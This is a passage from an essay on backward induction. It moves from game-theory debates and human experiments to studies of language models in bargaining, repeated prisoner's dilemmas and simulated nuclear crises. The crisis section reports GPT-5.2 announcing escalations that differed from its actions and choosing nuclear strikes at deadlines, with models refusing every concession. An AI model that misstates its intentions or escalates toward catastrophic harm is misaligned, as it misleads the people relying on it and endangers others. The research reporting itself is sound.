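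Part of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), Binmore accepts that Aumann's claim can be justified if the word is suitably reinterpreted. But players still need a rule for responding to an unexpected move, and common certainty at the start of the game doesn't give them one.

### The same path with different plans

One such rule is never to treat a surprising move as evidence about later moves. In *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Winter (1994) find that the weakest condition on players' rationality that implies backward induction is that each player knows that players will be rational at later decisions. Players need not know that earlier decisions were rational. Bob may think that Ann blundered at move 1, provided he is sure she won't blunder at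 move 3.

Catonini and Penta (2024), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, describe two ideas behind backward induction. Players can treat an unexpected move as a mistake, and they can predict the rest of the game without considering how they got there. Catonini and Penta find that the reasoning has to allow for the possibility that the move was a mistake, but doesn't strictly require players to think it was.

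The alternative is forward induction, in which players look for a purpose behind an unexpected move. According to *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021), a player using forward induction gives priority to trying to explain the move as rational, even if this means giving up some other belief about the opponent. A player using backward induction can instead treat the move as a slip and keep believing that everyone will be rational from now on. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) shows that in the centipede game, a player who reasons backward can even expect the opponent to follow the later part of a plan that called for stopping at move 1.

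These two ways of reasoning can lead to the same path of play with different plans behind it. In this invented game, Bob chooses between two divisions at the last move:

| Where the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob takes most at move 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Bob shares at move 4 | 6 | 4 |

Backward induction starts at move 4, where Bob does best by stopping. Ann would therefore stop at move 3, Bob at move 2, and Ann at move 1. But suppose Ann passes at move 1 and Bob assumes she had a reason. She gave up a certain 3, and she can get more only if the game reaches the end, where she gets 6, so she must intend to pass at move 3 as well. Bob should then pass at move 2, let her pass again, and take 5 at move 4.

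If Ann foresees this, she still stops at move 1, because passing would give her at most 1. Backward and forward induction therefore predict the same outcome, although Bob would stop at move 2 under backward induction and pass under forward induction. In *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (2022), Asheim notes that extensive form rationalizability, a well-known form of forward induction, leads to the backward induction outcome in games of perfect information.

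Someone who only watches the usual path of play can't tell which plan Bob has. To find out, they would have to put him at move 2. Likewise, two agents could reach the same peaceful settlements for years and then respond quite differently the first time a rival made an unexpected demand.

### The chain store and uncertain types

So far, Bob's doubts about Ann have come from a surprising move. Doubts that exist before the game begins can have a larger effect. Economists began studying such doubts because of a puzzle that Selten published in 1978.

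A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one competitor may enter the market. The competitors decide one after another, and each sees what happened in earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters, the store can accept it, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

In the last town the store would accept entry, because it has no later competitor to deter. A price war in town 19 therefore can't change what happens in town 20, so the store accepts entry there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. All 20 competitors enter, and the store gets 40. Yet it seems the store could do much better by fighting early. If three price wars were enough to keep the other 17 competitors out, it would get 85. Selten accepted the logic of backward induction but found deterrence a more convincing way to play. Kamiński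 (2017), in *Backward Induction*, counts this paradox and the centipede game among the examples that brought the method under criticism from the late 1970s.

In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that a small doubt about the store can resolve the paradox. Suppose competitors think there is a 1% chance that the store is the kind that always fights. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight too, because accepting entry would reveal that it is ordinary, and every later competitor would enter.

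We can solve this game from the end, using Selten's payoffs. A competitor stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is above 50%. In the last town an ordinary store won't fight, so the competitor stays out only if it thinks the store is more than 50% likely to be the type that always fights. One town earlier, an ordinary store will sometimes fight to protect its reputation, so a 25% chance of the fighting type is enough to keep the competitor out. The threshold halves with each earlier town. With seven towns left it is 1/128, or less than 1%.

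In equilibrium, the first 14 competitors all stay out. An ordinary store gets 70 from those towns and expects another 12 from the last six, so it expects 82 instead of 40. It never has to fight in the first 14 towns, because each competitor correctly expects that the store would fight if the competitor entered.

Something similar happens in the four-move centipede game. Suppose Ann thinks Bob might be someone who always passes. If an ordinary Bob were sure to stop at move 2, she would pass at move 1 only if the chance that he always passes were above 1/3. But an ordinary Bob sometimes gains by passing at move 2, because Ann may then think he always passes, pass again, and let him stop at move 4 with 6. In equilibrium, she therefore passes at move 1 if the chance is above 1/9. If each player had one more move, the threshold would be 1/27.

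Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson applied the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know which round is the last, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. Now suppose there is a small chance that one of them is a type who cooperates at first and then copies the other's previous move. The number of rounds in which anyone defects then has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game, so two rational players cooperate for most of a long game. A player that defects only near the end, or only in the last round as some language models do, could therefore be reasoning backward very well but have slight doubts about its opponent.

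The players in these models remain sequentially rational and still solve the game from its end, but they are no longer certain whom they are playing against. The kind of doubt matters, because a chance that the store is a type that never fights would not deter anyone. In a crisis, a government that hopes to be taken for a tougher type may resist a challenge it would have yielded to if its rival had known its preferences.

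### How people play

Kamiński calls the centipede game the primary example of a game where experimental results dramatically contradict backward induction. McKelvey and Palfrey published a well-known experiment on it in 1992. But given the 1/3 threshold, people who pass are not necessarily bad at looking ahead.

Two teams tried to separate foresight from expectations by studying chess players, who are used to thinking several moves ahead. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that expert players were more likely to follow the equilibrium against other experts than against students. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, interpret this as stronger players exploiting the mistakes of weaker ones. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) did not find this pattern. In their study, players who were good at backward induction were no more likely to stop early in the centipede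 game, and they argued that researchers should test backward induction with games that depend only on that skill.

Chess experts did well when tested on a game called Race to 100. Kamiński works through a game of this kind, in which two players take turns naming whole numbers. The first number must be from 1 to 10, each later one must exceed the last by 1 to 10, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who says 89 can then win, because the opponent must say a number from 90 to 99. To be sure of saying 89, a player has to say 78 first, and so on back to 1. The first player can therefore win by starting with 1, whatever the opponent does, so expectations about the opponent don't matter in this game.

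The two studies disagree about whether chess experts stop early, but both suggest that early stopping is a poor measure of foresight. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that early stopping depended on the opponent, and Levitt, List and Sadoff found that it was unrelated to players' skill at a game where the opponent doesn't matter.

Expectations don't explain every failure, though. In a different game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. With only two players the lower number always wins, so nobody can do better than 0. Alekseenko and colleagues report that in a 2008 experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel, only 10% of students and 37% of people at economics and psychology conferences chose 0. This shows that many people miss a choice that is best against any opponent, although it doesn't test backward induction, because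 the players choose at the same time.

Bargaining experiments are closer to a crisis. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, ran a three-round bargaining game in which the equilibrium offer was $1.25 and an equal split was $2.50. The average offer was $2.11. Fairness alone doesn't explain this, because people offered only a little less when they knew they were playing against a robot. The researchers also recorded which payoffs people looked at on a computer display, and found that most didn't look far enough ahead to solve the game.

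People quickly learned backward induction when Johnson and colleagues taught it to them. When trained people then bargained with untrained people, offers averaged around $1.68, about halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. The trained players may have adjusted to opponents who didn't reason backward, but the average alone doesn't show which side changed its behaviour.

In another bargaining experiment from 2002, Binmore and colleagues tested backward induction without assuming that people care only about money. They compared two-stage bargaining games with one-stage games in which the payoff from refusing an offer varied. People who reason backward should play the second stage as they would play it on its own, and they should make the same opening offer if an equivalent payoff replaces the second stage. Players systematically violated both conditions, so a taste for fairness alone can't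 account for the results.

Critics of laboratory experiments object that the stakes are small and people have little practice. *High-stakes failures of backward induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies 10,071 rounds of a game on the American television show *The Price Is Right*, from 1979 to 2021. Three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 up to 100. After seeing the result, each can keep it or spin again and add the two results. The highest total wins, but anyone who goes over 100 is out. The winner goes on to a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars.

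Under backward induction, the first contestant should spin again on anything below 70. Overall, 93.4% of first contestants and 95.9% of second contestants made the optimal choice, but most of these choices were easy. When the first spin was close to the threshold, the figures fell to 72.9% and 79.5%. When first contestants erred, they nearly always stopped too soon. In these close cases they should have spun again 49.1% of the time but did so only 23.3% of the time. With prizes typical of the later years, stopping at 60 cost a first contestant $1,189 on average.

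First contestants' reluctance to spin again could in principle be a sensible response to later contestants' mistakes, which make a second spin less valuable. Klein Teeselink and colleagues tested this with a model in which contestants make random errors and expect others to make them too. The model left most of the reluctance unexplained. In the close cases, first contestants still spun again 21.7 percentage points less often than it predicted.

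Tenorio and Cason had earlier suggested in *To Spin or Not to Spin?* that people would rather lose by doing nothing than by going over 100. When Klein Teeselink and colleagues added this preference to their model, it explained first contestants better but second contestants worse. They then allowed for contestants who think only about beating the next player. This explains why first contestants stop too soon, since beating one opponent takes a lower score than beating two, and it predicts no such error for second contestants, who have only one opponent left. With this change, the gap for first contestants in the close cases fell from 21.7 points to 0.3.

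By one estimate, about 41% of game show contestants looked only one step ahead. The figure comes from fitting a model to their choices, not from observing their reasoning, and contestants are not a random sample of people. Still, this evidence comes closer than the centipede experiments to separating limited foresight from doubts about the opponent. The estimated share who looked only one step ahead fell over the decades, from 65% in the earliest of four periods to 18% in the latest.

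## What language models do in multi-stage games

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes game theory textbooks. A model may therefore be able to explain backward induction, but it may still not use it when it plays. To see how a model plays, researchers describe a game in words, ask for a move, report the other side's move, and ask for the model's next move.

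In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues had language models bargain with each other on a platform called NegotiationArena. In the one-offer ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, played this game rationally but did not carry the reasoning over to a version with three turns.

Extra turns can change how much a player should demand, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose A and B are dividing a sum worth 1, which halves after every refusal. A makes the first and third offers, and B makes the second. At the third offer, 0.25 is left, and A can keep nearly all of it. At the second offer, 0.5 is left, so B has to give A 0.25 to get its agreement and keeps the other 0.25. A therefore has to offer B 0.25 at the start, and can keep 0.75. A could keep nearly everything in a one-offer game,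 but if it demands that much in the three-turn game, B will refuse and A will end up with 0.25.

STEER, a benchmark from the same year, tested backward induction among other skills. A test question can show whether a language model can solve a game presented as an exercise. Crisis bargaining models also assume that players apply the method unprompted while an opponent makes its own moves.

### Bargaining over a contract

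Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared the behavior of newer models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with a flagship, a mid-tier and an older "baseline" model from each company.

In the game, a buyer and a seller negotiate over how many units the buyer will order and how much it will pay in total. The seller makes each unit for 30 and the buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they never agree. Both know each side's discount factor. The models' instructions included all of this but no advice on what to offer or what to infer from the other side's offers.

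The game resembles a crisis in which one side doesn't know the other's cost of war, except that the players lose only the deal if bargaining breaks down.

In equilibrium, the buyer and seller settle within two rounds. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer in round two, which the seller accepts. Agreement takes an average of 1 round when the buyer opens and 1.5 when the seller does, or 1.25 overall. To play this way, the seller has to predict how each type of buyer would respond to its offer, and the buyer has to work out what it would get by refusing.

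In each of the main experiment's 2,160 negotiations, a model bargained with a copy of itself. The models agreed in 98.9% of them, but took 2.98 rounds on average. Their deals produced 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit if delay is ignored, but only 66.2% if it is counted. The equilibrium figure, counting delay, is 96.4%.

| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Average rounds | Share of possible profit, ignoring delay | Share counting delay | Share in equilibrium, counting delay |
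|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% | 96.1% |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% | 95.4% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% | 96.7% |

Liang and Xu put the loss from delay alone at 21% to 34% of the possible profit, depending on the discount factors. The rest of the shortfall comes from poor terms and failed negotiations.

The models responded only slightly to impatience. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 loses 60% of a deal's value with each round of waiting, so the same profit is worth only 16% as much in round three as in round one. Pairs with such a buyer still took an average of 2.63 rounds, about three quarters of a round less than pairs in which both sides were patient. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the game, the average rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02.

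Much of the delay seems to begin with the seller's opening offer. At these prices, the order that maximizes joint profit equals average demand, which is 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one. Buyers who opened proposed close to these amounts, averaging 77.8 and 41.6 units. Sellers who opened proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two optimal orders. An order of 60 would produce roughly 83% of the possible joint profit with a high-demand buyer and 62% with a low-demand one. Liang and Xu conclude that the sellers were offering a compromise instead of using the offer to find out which type of buyer they faced.

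The buyers' tactics were also only partly right. A high-demand buyer can gain by pretending to have low demand, and a low-demand buyer can gain by proving that its demand is low. Liang and Xu classified the reasoning behind each turn and found both tactics mostly where theory predicts. High-demand buyers pretended to be the other type at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers. But in equilibrium, buyers should pretend most when they are least patient, and the models pretended least in that case.

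### Stronger models took longer

The flagship models took longer to settle than weaker models, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.93 for the mid-tier models and 2.75 for the baseline models. One would expect the opposite if backward induction came with general ability. The flagships reached better deals, worth 98.9% of the possible profit compared with 91.0% for the baseline models, but once delay is counted the two groups are almost equal, at 65.3% and 65.4%.

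The individual models differed widely. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, took an average of 3.75 rounds to reach a deal. Its deals were worth 98.7% of the possible profit before accounting for delay and 50.8% after, the lowest after-delay figure of the nine models. Google's baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached equally good deals in 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3% of the possible profit after delay.

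Taking longer can sometimes be worthwhile, though. Liang and Xu also had OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, bargain with the weaker GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5.2 as the seller instead of GPT-5-mini, negotiations lasted 0.43 rounds longer and the seller's average profit was $931 instead of $680. At a discount factor of 0.9, which the seller had in three of the four settings, the extra delay reduces the value of its profit by only about 4%. Holding out was probably worth it for GPT-5.2 against this opponent. In equilibrium, however, a buyer would expect the seller to hold out, so it would offer acceptable terms at the start. When two copies of the same model both hold out, they share the cost of the delay and neither gains an advantage.

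When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason for longer before each move, it settled sooner and kept more of the profit after delay. Its share of the profit and the quality of its deals before delay did not change.

All nine models also divided the profit more evenly than the equilibrium predicts, much as people did in the three-round bargaining experiment. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyer received 40.2% of the profit, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the seller was impatient and the buyer patient, the buyer received 70.9%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium.

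The split of the profit also depended on which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers received about 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In equilibrium the split would be the same for all of them, because they had the same payoffs, order of moves and information.

In Rubinstein's model, seeming patient raises a player's share. Liang and Xu also tested this, telling both sides that the buyer's discount factor was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 but always calculating the buyer's payoff at 0.9. Five of the nine models did better on average as buyers when the instructions understated their patience, but none did as sellers. A negotiator that reasoned like Rubinstein's players would seldom gain by seeming less patient than it was, but one that wastes rounds can gain if the understated figure leads it to settle earlier.

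All of these results could reflect weak foresight or doubts about the opponent, since haggling makes sense against an opponent who is expected to haggle. Doubts explain less convincingly why very impatient buyers waited so long, because each extra round reduced the deal's value to them by more than half, however the opponent reasoned.

### Deals that were worse than no deal

The weakest models, the baseline tier, made a more basic error. They accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. In 109 of the 138 losing contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods, and in the other 29 the seller agreed to a price below its costs.

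Avoiding these contracts takes no foresight, because either side could get zero by never agreeing, and the instructions told the models to reject any offer that would lose them money. Liang and Xu note that the models may have miscalculated, failed to check, or ignored the instruction.

Two models that do not reason before they answer accepted nearly all of the losing contracts. GPT-4o-mini accepted a losing contract in 36.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that reasons first, did so in 2.9%. The two non-reasoning models were also among the oldest, so their age could partly explain the difference.

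In a crisis, the equivalent mistake would be to accept terms worse than war. A player that did this would make war less likely but fare badly in the peace, because its rival could demand terms outside the bargaining range. The short-sighted players in the preventive war example made a different mistake. They judged the present offer correctly but overlooked what would come after it.

### Ten rounds with a known end

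Bargaining games test whether players can foresee the other side's reply, while the repeated prisoner's dilemma tests whether they will reason back from a known final round. Backward induction in the repeated prisoner's dilemma leads to defection in every round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play this game and 37 others. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The instructions gave the number of rounds, which was ten, and the current round.

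The models behaved very differently from each other. The table shows how often some of them cooperated, averaged over a group of similar games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
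| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time in the last round, when the opponent could no longer reward or punish it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of games in round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. Affonso reports that people in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round, less often than Claude Opus 4.6 but more often than the other two models.

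A perfect backward reasoner would defect in all ten rounds, but so would a player that never thinks past the current round, because defecting always brings more points in that round. GPT-5 Nano comes closest to this solution, but that does not by itself show that it reasons backward better than the other models.

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is also ambiguous. Defecting in round ten only requires recognizing that no rounds remain. Backward induction requires a further step, in which a player recognizes that cooperating in round nine can't earn cooperation in round ten, and so defects in round nine as well. Gemini 3 Pro often didn't take that step. But Kreps and his colleagues showed that even a player who fully understood this reasoning could have a reason to keep cooperating if it thought the opponent might reward cooperation. Affonso interprets the pattern this way.

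The opponents in this experiment did sometimes reward cooperation. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against simple programs. One program copied its opponent's previous move, another always cooperated and another always defected. With the standard payoffs, three simplified plans would earn these totals over ten rounds:

| Plan | Against the copier | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
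|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the opponent in every round | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Copy the opponent, but defect in round ten | 32 | 32 | 9 |
| Defect in every round | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 roughly followed the first plan, Gemini 3 Pro the second and GPT-5 Nano the third. Against the copier, the second plan earns more than twice as much as the backward induction solution. Starting to defect in round nine instead of round ten would lower the total from 32 to 30. So if Gemini 3 Pro believed it was facing a copier, defecting only at the end was the best choice. The models did not know that their opponents were programs, since the instructions described each opponent only as another player.

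Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last round doesn't show whether it could have reasoned backward. Unlike earlier rounds, the last one requires no induction, because no rounds follow it and defecting brings more points. Either the model's choice depended on something besides its own points, or it did not treat the round as final.

A player that cares about more than points might even arrive at cooperation by backward induction. Suppose both players will cooperate in round ten as long as the other cooperated in round nine. Defecting in round nine would then gain a player 2 points immediately and lose it 2 in round ten. The player would be indifferent if it cared only about points, but even a slight preference for mutual cooperation would make cooperating the better choice in both rounds. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may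 just not be inclined to apply backward induction here.

The averages also don't show how much the models reacted to their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent defected. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77.5% and 2.8%. So a cooperation rate of about 55% in round nine mostly reflects how many opponents were still cooperating by then, not near-random choices by either model.

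The data are also limited because the strongest models played each opponent only once per game. Affonso gives two sample sizes for them, about 7 sequences each in one place and 56 to 90 games in another, but the published percentages fit the larger numbers. The rates also pool several games, and full defection is not always the solution. In one game, two players harvest a shared resource of 100 units that collapses if they take more than 70. In equilibrium they stop just short of that limit, so some restraint is rational even in the last round.

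Affonso's games also included the centipede game, with six and with ten moves, which is a more direct test. However, the main result is a "strategic depth" score that combines centipede with games in which players move simultaneously, such as guessing a fraction of the average, so we can't tell from it how far ahead a model looked. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.90. Affonso tested three of the models in two versions, and each scored higher in the version that reasoned before answering.

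The differences between versions of a model may matter most for predicting conflict. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between OpenAI's small models GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. A rival that had learned how one version behaves could be badly wrong about the next, even though the game and its backward induction solution had not changed. For the same reason, these results may not carry over to models newer than the latest ones Affonso tested (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

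### When players do not know the end

Backward induction predicts defection in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma only if the players know which round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study that overlooked this condition. Seven models played several games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Affonso's standard version. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the instructions gave only the current round number. The earlier version compared the models' cooperation with the backward induction solution for a game with a known end.

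Suppose instead that each player thinks every round will be followed by another with probability q, and that both players will cooperate until one defects and then defect for good. Cooperating is worth 3 / (1 - q) on average. Defecting now brings 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + q / (1 - q) on average. Cooperation is at least as good if q is 0.5 or more. With q at 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9. A perfectly selfish and far-sighted player could therefore have cooperated throughout the experiment, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun no longer treat the models' cooperation as a departure from equilibrium.

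They found a second problem in the records. Their limit on the length of each response also counted hidden reasoning, and some models reached the limit before giving an answer. The software recorded each missing answer as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2.

With these false defections included, cooperation seemed to fall to 76% as the game went on. In the valid responses, it fell only from 94.5% in the first two rounds to 89.5% in the last five, so the software had produced most of the apparent decline. Researchers would expect cooperation to decline gradually towards the end if players knew the end was approaching, but these players didn't know when the game would end.

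The same fault could make a model that failed to answer look skilled. In an auction game, the software replaced missing bids with the equilibrium bid, so Kimi K2, which failed to give a usable answer 88.8% of the time, seemed to bid almost perfectly.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether a model's choices depend on how the instructions describe the game. In a ten-round game, players claimed to hold a number at least as high as their real one and could challenge each other's claims. When GPT-4o-mini's number was 3 or lower, it bluffed 7.9% of the time under the original instructions, but 67.4% and 65.0% of the time under two rewritten versions with the same payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on numbers that low about 58% or 59% of the time under all three versions.

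Backward induction uses only the payoffs, the order of moves and what each player knows, so rewording the instructions should make no difference. Yet rewording them greatly changed GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. The experiment doesn't show which words were responsible, because the original instructions used the word "bluff" and the rewritten ones also displayed the permitted claims differently. But a prediction based on the game alone would have been wrong for at least one version of the instructions.

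### Simulated nuclear crises

These experiments all used abstract games or commercial deals. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, mostly against each other. Some scenarios concerned alliances or resources, and others concerned the fear of a first strike or the survival of a regime.

Every turn, each side assessed the situation and forecast what the other would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

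Payne had both sides move at the same time, partly because taking turns would reduce a crisis to a simple backward induction problem. But players who move at the same time can still use backward induction. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players choose at once in each round, and they can still reason backward from the last round.

Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. Claude Sonnet 4 had six wins and no losses without a deadline, but two wins and four losses with one, although its median highest action stayed around 850. Gemini 3 Flash won one of four games without a deadline and three of eight with one.

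A deadline gives a losing side a reason to escalate on the last turn, because it is about to lose anyway and the opponent can no longer retaliate. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline, and two ended in a nuclear strike on the last turn.

In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced a serious escalation but did much less. On the final turn it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which scores 725. The simulation occasionally replaces an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and it turned this choice into full nuclear war. In the other game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which scores 950, and an accident again turned the choice into full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war itself, but both choices were far more aggressive than its play without a deadline.

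GPT-5.2's opponents did not prepare for the change. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In the game that GPT-5.2 ended with the nuclear campaign, Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. In the other game, Gemini wrote that "'crying wolf' behaviour may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike" but still forecast only a nuclear threat. That forecast was not far from what GPT-5.2 chose, since the accident caused much of the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

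These forecasts show what each side expected of the other, a part of the backward induction assumption that the other experiments hardly test. Claude and Gemini predicted the end of the game largely from how GPT-5.2 had behaved earlier. A player using backward induction would have worked out GPT-5.2's best move once it had nothing left to lose, and would have acted on that prediction sooner, because a side that expects a strike on the last turn has a reason to settle or attack before then. The six deadline games that ended earlier might contain some reasoning of this kind, but Payne does not compare them with an equilibrium that could confirm it.

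Payne measures a model's credibility by how closely its actions match its announcements and stated goals, and opponents often rated GPT-5.2 highly. In crisis bargaining models, however, a promise is credible only if the side making it will have reason to keep it. A losing side has little reason to keep a promise of restraint on the last turn, however reliable it has been until then, so an opponent that relies on its record will predict its actions correctly for most of the game but not at the deadline.

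The comparison between games with and without deadlines is weaker than it looks. Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and acknowledges that different stakes may explain part of the change. There were also only 21 games. The games without a deadline still had a maximum of 40 turns, and in one of the two that lasted that long, Claude announced nuclear posturing on turn 40 but threatened a strategic strike instead. If Claude knew about the limit, this may also have been a response to a last turn.

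In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Their most accommodating choice was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. In Slantchev's three-move crisis, by contrast, a defender gives in to a tough challenger. Payne's game has no payoffs that would show when giving in was the better choice, so refusing to concede may or may not have been a mistake. But if models also refused when war was clearly worse than yielding, a challenger that escalated because it expected the defender to give in would end up at war.

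## Whether models cannot reason backward or are doing something else

A language model that departs from the backward induction solution may be unable to work it out. It may also be able to work it out but not attempt to, pursue something other than the payoffs in its instructions, or predict that the other player will depart. The same move can fit any of these explanations, but they have different implications for a crisis. For example, a model that can't do the calculation will go wrong against any opponent, while one that departs only because it predicts that its opponent will depart should change its play once it has information about who the opponent is.

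### Four explanations for one offer

Consider again the three-turn bargaining game in which a sum worth 1 halves after every refusal. Backward induction has A offer B 0.25 at the start. Suppose a language model playing A offers 0.5 instead. Researchers could look for the reason by changing one thing at a time:

- They could solve the later turns for A, by telling it that bargaining ends if B refuses and that each side then gets 0.25.
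- They could advise A to work back from the last offer.
- They could tell A that B is a program that accepts any offer unless refusing would pay it more.
- They could take away B's power to refuse.

The table shows what A would then offer under each explanation.

| Why A offered 0.5 | Later turns already solved | Advice to work backward | B is a payoff-maximizing program | B cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
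| It cannot finish the calculation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It does not start the calculation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It prefers an equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It expects B to refuse less than half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

These predictions assume that only one explanation applies and that A can at least foresee B's reply to a single offer. In real models, several explanations may apply at once. Advice to work backward may also hint at the answer the researcher wants, so a model that couldn't reason backward might still give that answer.

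No study discussed here makes all four changes to the same game. The evidence comes from separate experiments that each bear on one or two of the explanations.

### A final round that changed little

An experiment in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) seems to show that models cannot reason backward. Teo tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

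In the main game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot gives every player 0.4 tokens, so the group receives 1.6 but the player who contributed it loses 0.6. A player who cares only about its own tokens should therefore contribute nothing in the last round and, by backward induction, nothing in the earlier rounds either.

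Teo told some models that the game would last ten rounds, and others that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. When players don't know which round will be the last, even a selfish player can benefit from cooperating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If everyone gives all 20 tokens each round until somebody stops, and nobody gives after that, a player who keeps giving earns 160 tokens on average, compared with 124 for one who stops at once.

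The version of the largest model (32 billion parameters) trained to follow instructions gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. Smaller models gave about the same either way, as did versions of any size without that training. But when Teo added the sentence "This is the final round," the largest model still gave its usual amount at every temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) but one. Teo treats the exception as noise.

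Teo concludes that the models recognize a type of game and recall the level of cooperation associated with it, without working anything out as the rounds pass. People in Teo's comparison data contributed 0.91 fewer tokens with each round, whereas the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

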